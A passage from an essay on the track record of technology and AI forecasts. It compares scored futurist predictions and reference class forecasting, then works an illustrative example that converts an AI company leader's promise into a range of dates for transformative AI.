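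Companies would find it harder to work around an AI's inability to learn from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. An employee who makes a mistake in the first week usually avoids it in the second. If an AI cannot do this, it will keep performing like a new employee, however the company reorganises its work.

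The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, checking an AI's attempt takes two, and the person must do the task from scratch if the attempt is bad. The task then takes seven hours on average if half the attempts succeed, and three if 90% do. The time falls close to zero, and designing a department around the AI becomes worthwhile, only when the AI is so dependable that nobody needs to check its work. A firm that waits until then may look slow to adopt AI even though it is responding sensibly to what AI can do.

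*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways AI might improve. It might improve suddenly at small groups of tasks, like a wave, or gradually across many tasks at once, like a tide. The researchers are testing this on more than 3,000 tasks from the labour market. A wave could automate one occupation while barely changing national productivity, whereas a tide could leave most jobs apparently unchanged for years until AI met employers' standards in many of them at around the same time.

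## What the cases share and what they imply for transformative AI

AI will transform the economy only after it can do the work and employers have reorganised around it. Past forecasts of AI's capability and of technology's adoption have tended to err in opposite directions, so the same correction for "hype" cannot fix both kinds of forecast.

In the table, "too early" means the forecast date passed before the event happened, and "too late" means the event happened before the forecast date. The learning cycle is roughly how long developers wait between trying something and finding out whether it worked.

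| Case | Milestone | Forecast dates | Learning cycle | Physical construction | Near-perfect reliability | Changes needed elsewhere | Forecasters' incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and Mars | Capability, settlement | Too early, except Apollo | Months for test flights, 26 months for Mars landings | Very large | Essential | Public money or paying customers | Win funding |
| Factories | Adoption, output | Too early | Months to years | Large | Important | Layout, training, management | Impress investors |
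| Driverless cars | Capability, adoption | Too early | Days for software, years to prove safety | Small | Essential | Regulators' approval | Raise money, match rivals |
| Chips and solar panels | Capability, cost | About right for chips, too late for solar | Months to two years | Large, but repetitive | Less important | Few at first, power grids later | Chipmakers follow a shared plan, agencies lose little by caution |
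| Expert predictions about AI | Mostly capability | Too early in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly too late since 2021 | Hours to months | Data centres | Unnecessary for test scores | None for test scores | Reputation |
| Length of AI tasks | Capability | Mostly too late | Hours to months | Data centres | Unnecessary at 50% success | None | Accuracy, reputation |
| AI 2027 | Capability, research speed | Scenario somewhat too early, later forecasts partly too late | Hours to months | Data centres | Important for unsupervised research | Some, inside AI companies | Draw attention to risks |
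| Work and the economy | Adoption, economic effect | Company heads too early, others often about right | Months to years | Usually small | Often important | Procedures, checking, legal responsibility | Sell AI products |

### What goes with early and late dates

Forecast dates were usually too early where a technology had to be nearly perfect before anyone could use it, or where other people had to change their buildings, budgets or habits. A driverless taxi that can handle only 40% of junctions, for example, is not useful. Forecast dates were more often too late where developers could try many times and partial success counted, as on a test where a model that solves 40% of the problems scores 40%.

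Whether a technology requires physical construction matters less to its pace than one might expect. Solar plants have to be built, yet they spread much faster than officially projected, while driverless cars use existing roads and arrived years late. Factories make solar panels by the million, which gives manufacturers many chances to find savings. SpaceX had far fewer chances to improve Starship, which it flew only 15 times in three and a half years.

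Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of six features. The forecasters with the most to gain from early dates were mostly promoting rockets, factories and cars, so the delays could be due to either the technology or the forecasters' incentives.

Forecasters of the same technology can err in opposite directions. Car executives expected driverless taxis too early, while Rodney Brooks expected one kind to arrive about eight years later than it did. Over the 18 months to October 2026, the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic about AI, and superforecasters were too pessimistic. *Futurism's Track Record* describes a similar split, in which futurists set dates too early but educated opinion nearly always underestimates what will become feasible.

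The direction of the error also varies by milestone, even among the same forecasters. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern about AI.

### Scored collections of long-range forecasts

These cases are not typical. People remember the promises of Mars colonies because they were so wrong, and Moore's law because it lasted so long. Collections of many scored forecasts are a useful check, although the people who score them disagree widely.

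The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 likely innovations in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for an absurd idea. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The widespread use of computers in business was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst.

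Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker than expecting 90 to 95% of them to come true. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept odds of up to five to one in favour, a probability of 83%. They must have thought the main 100 were more likely than that, so Muehlhauser concludes they were hugely overconfident.

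The forecasts on computers and communication did much better than the rest. Albright (2002) attributes this to trends toward cheaper, more capable equipment that were already visible in 1967.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted to study people who had not become famous by predicting correctly. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and considered only their non-fiction. The research firm Arb Research searched about a third of it for predictions. The table covers predictions about events at least 30 years ahead. The last column adds a stricter calculation that counts every ambiguous prediction and near miss as wrong.

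| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Stricter success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in preparation. He also expected people to read documents on their phone screens. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. Of the predictions Arb rated as difficult, Clarke got 58% right, Asimov 48% and Heinlein 6%. Karnofsky considers the overall record "fine". In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), Arb concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

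The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion about the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. By Luu's count, Patrick Dixon got 10% of his predictions right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited the same list of Kurzweil's predictions as evidence that Kurzweil was 86% accurate.

Luu blames Kurzweil's habit of rounding up trends and assuming they would accelerate. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. The true rate was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

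Luu found better records among people with detailed knowledge of their field, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. This comparison is weaker because Luu picked these people from memory, partly for their good records, and most of Yegge's predictions were for only five to ten years ahead.

### Why the scorers disagree

Luu objects that Karnofsky leaves out near misses, which Luu thinks should count as wrong. This can explain little of the gap between Clarke's 47% success rate and Kurzweil's 7%, because counting every ambiguous case as wrong lowers Clarke's rate only to 40%.

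Arb and Luu also disagree about what counts as a prediction. Arb gave credit for statements that an existing trend would continue and for statements that something "may well" happen, which Luu considers impossible to disprove. They also studied different people, so part of the gap between their results may reflect a real difference in forecasting accuracy.

Luu and Karnofsky even disagree about how to total one set of ratings. Volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Of all their ratings, 12% were "true" and 52% were "false". Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three predictions (3%) came out as true. But averaging pushes results towards the middle of the scale, so it also hides failures, and only 32 predictions (30%) came out as false.

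Karnofsky mainly wants to know whether thoughtful people can make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true, whereas Luu wants to know whether to rely on a prediction exactly as written. Luu's standard is more useful for judging a dated promise, and Karnofsky's for deciding whether to take an idea like transformative AI seriously at all.

A success rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that past studies almost never compared forecasters with a simple baseline, such as an opinion poll or an extrapolated trend. Many forecasts were also too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how accurate they had to be.

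Other collections have scored higher. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* gives an average accuracy of 0.76 for 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked clearly affected accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that in a related 2012 study for the US Defense Department, methods based on measured trends predicted timing better than opinion did.

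### Reference class forecasting

Few of these collections record how late the missed predictions came true. To correct a predicted date, a forecaster needs a set of similar projects with known delays. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this kind of comparison in the 1970s.

Kahneman had learned the lesson from his own work, as Flyvbjerg (2006) retells in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. He had joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members privately estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, a slip ratio of 3.2 to 5.3. Schools rarely used the curriculum.

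Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new one. The forecaster then finds out how the past projects' results were distributed and places the new project within that distribution. In practice this usually means moving the first guess towards the average of the class and widening the range around it.

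Flyvbjerg found that railways cost on average 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more and roads 20% more. The forecasts had not improved in 70 years. He argues that if poor data were the main cause, forecasts would have been too high about as often as too low, and the errors would have shrunk as methods improved. He blames both honest optimism and deliberate understatement by people who want their projects approved. The British government adopted his method for large transport projects in 2004.

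In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2022) recalls discussing with Kahneman whether optimism or misrepresentation was to blame, and concluding that the answer was "Both". The method works in either case, so forecasters can use it to correct an AI company's promised date without deciding whether the company's leader is sincere.

Choosing the reference class is the difficult part. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who pointed out in 1949 that any event belongs to many reference classes, which give different probabilities. The choice greatly affects the probability assigned to a promise that AI will reach some milestone in two years.

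| Reference class | Slip ratio | "Two years" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters on AI's Olympiad gold medal | 0.2 | 5 months |
| Students finishing a thesis | 1.6 | 3.3 years |
| Tesla's production target for the Model 3 | 2.2 | 4.4 years |
| Heads of AI companies on AI | 1 to 3 | 2 to 6 years |
| GM's forecast of robotaxis in big cities | 3.5 | 7 years |

The record of AI company heads fits best, because the technology, the speakers and their incentives are all similar. But the evidence is thin, because the range comes from Todd's impression of promises about six months ahead, and a longer promise leaves more time for something to go wrong or for progress to speed up. The superforecasters' ratio would be a poor choice, since they were outsiders who expected slow progress.

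People also use the phrase "outside view" for much looser comparisons. Daniel Kokotajlo noticed people, including himself, applying it to many different kinds of reasoning, and in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* he recommended naming the actual method instead. Flyvbjerg's method requires a set of real outcomes, so a remark that AI resembles electricity is only an analogy until someone collects the dates.

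### Is AI a normal technology?

Flyvbjerg concedes that his method has trouble with unfamiliar technologies, for which precedents are hard to find, and that it may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any on record. People who expect transformative AI soon think it is such a case.

Predictions of runaway progress are much older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil later argued that each technology follows an S-curve, but that a new one always takes over before growth stops, so overall progress stays exponential.

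Fisher and Severini think the dispute is mostly about how people read history, and that technical knowledge settles less of it than experts suppose. Anyone who claims that transformation is inevitable has to show that the trends will continue and that the final machine is possible. Sceptics can point out that the trends behind similar predictions eventually slowed, and that AI has so far spread through the economy much as electricity and computers did, held back by checking, training and old procedures. On this view, the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims AI will avoid the usual delays.

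The best argument for exempting AI is that it can speed up its own development. Earlier technologies did this to some extent. Engineers design chips on computers, and Newcomen's steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal. But people still had to do the research, and doubling chip density eventually took 18 times as many researchers as it once had. If AI could do that research, a company could add researchers by adding computers.

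METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence that this has begun. It also makes the dispute less philosophical than Fisher and Severini suggested in January 2025, because outsiders can at least partly measure whether AI is speeding up research.

A speed-up may still fall well short of an explosion. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, Ord points out that research also involves choosing experiments, noticing which problems matter and inventing new designs, which AI had not shown it could do. Even if AI had all those skills, progress might flatten as the problems get harder. METR's findings, reported four months later, make it hard to argue that AI barely helps. But people were still directing the research, so Ord's main doubt remains.

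Faster research would not remove every other delay. Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who still lacks experience, contacts and other people's trust. He thinks the system might take between six months and 20 years to match senior staff, depending on the job. Running more copies would help it learn some things faster, but it could not gain experience of a recession until one happened.

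### From "two years" to a range of dates

A forecaster could combine these considerations as follows. Suppose that in December 2026 the head of an AI company says AI will be able to do most office work in two years. Multiplying the two years by a slip ratio between 1 and 3 gives two to six years, or December 2028 to December 2032.

METR's trend gives a separate estimate. Suppose doing most office work means completing tasks that take a person between a month (167 hours) and a year (2,000 hours), with an 80% success rate. If today's 50% horizon is 40 hours and the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, AI has to progress from 8 hours:

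log₂(167 ÷ 8) = 4.4 doublings, or log₂(2,000 ÷ 8) = 8.0 doublings

AI would meet the shorter requirement in 16 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and the longer one in 56 months if they double every seven months. This range of about 1.3 to 4.6 years is probably too optimistic, because METR's tasks are cleaner than most office work. If AI's horizon on messy work is a tenth as long as on METR's tasks, meeting either requirement takes another 3.3 doublings, which adds one to two years.

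One way to use both estimates is to take the geometric mean of the two lower ends and of the two upper ends, which treats halving and doubling as equal errors:

√(2 × 1.3) = 1.6 years, and √(6 × 4.6) = 5.3 years

The combined range should not be much narrower than the originals. Company heads watch the same trend, so their agreement with it adds little.

A timeline for transformative AI needs a separate allowance for adoption. Personal computers replaced word-processing machines within a few years, whereas electric motors took 20 years to go from 5% to about half of factory power. Allowing two to 20 years covers both cases, though it slightly overstates the delay because firms are already adopting weaker AI.

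Finally, suppose AI research doubles the pace of progress, which halves the wait for capability. Suppose also that AI helps firms reorganise, so that adoption takes one to five years.

| Step | Wait in years | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Company leader's promise | 2 | December 2028 |
| Apply a slip ratio of 1 to 3 | 2 to 6 | December 2028 to December 2032 |
| Combine with METR's trend | 1.6 to 5.3 | Mid-2028 to early 2032 |
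| Add 2 to 20 years for adoption | 3.6 to 25 | Mid-2030 to early 2052 |
| With acceleration instead | 1.8 to 7.7 | Late 2028 to mid-2034 |

The forecaster must now decide how likely the acceleration is. The next table treats each of the last two ranges as the middle 80% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then mixes the two curves.

| Chance of acceleration | Transformative AI by end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | Median |
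|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 52% | Mid-2036 |
| 10% | 25% | 57% | 2035 |
| 30% | 35% | 66% | Late 2033 |
| 50% | 45% | 74% | Mid-2032 |

Raising the chance of acceleration from 10% to 50% moves the median about three years earlier. The time allowed for adoption can matter more. Electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity sharply, and allowing five to 40 years for adoption would move the median without acceleration from 2036 to 2044.

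These inputs are illustrative, and the example leaves out several possible causes of delay. Governments or companies might deliberately slow AI development, or current methods might stop improving before AI can do the work. Someone who takes those possibilities seriously should move the late end of the range later.

### Preparing without knowing the date

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord puts his median for transformative AI at 2038, with a wide 80% range of three to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This milestone is different from a transformed economy but equally demanding.

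Ord argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range. Someone who is sure of 2028, or sure of 2045, has to believe that equally capable people are very unlikely to be right. Many of those people are uncertain themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AGI but gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

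Disagreement among experts is a weaker reason for doubt when some of them have newer evidence. After METR's findings in November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates much earlier. Yet even they gave AGI only a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so a government that planned only for that date would be taking a large risk.

Broad uncertainty about when AI will arrive does not justify assuming the most convenient date. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, because it may come too late to do much. Ord wants governments to put extra effort into preparing for AI to come early, when they would be least ready.

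He also defends projects that take years to have an effect, such as founding a research field, negotiating a treaty or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he sees a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. It keeps 65% under the worked example's 30% chance of acceleration, so its value before this discount would have to be about one and a half times that of a project that has its effect at once for the two to be equal.

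A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* accepts the broad range but thinks most people should still concentrate on the next few years. The commenter gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years. The commenter also argues that early arrival would be more dangerous, and that preparations for it tend to be useful even if AI comes later, whereas slow projects may be worthless if AI comes soon. This argument is persuasive for work such as monitoring AI systems, which helps whenever they arrive, but less so for treaties and new institutions, which nobody can produce quickly. Ord answers that individuals should specialise, as long as somebody is preparing for each period.

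Governments can also tie decisions to events instead of dates. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on signs that would make officials rethink their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They would match each policy to the relevant evidence. Safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can respond to job losses and productivity figures.

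The first of those signs could appear soon. If AI completes 40-hour tasks half the time, two-week (80-hour) tasks are one doubling away, which would take about four to seven months on METR's trends. Reliable work at that length would take longer, but an agency that reviews its plans once a year could easily learn of the change months after it happened.
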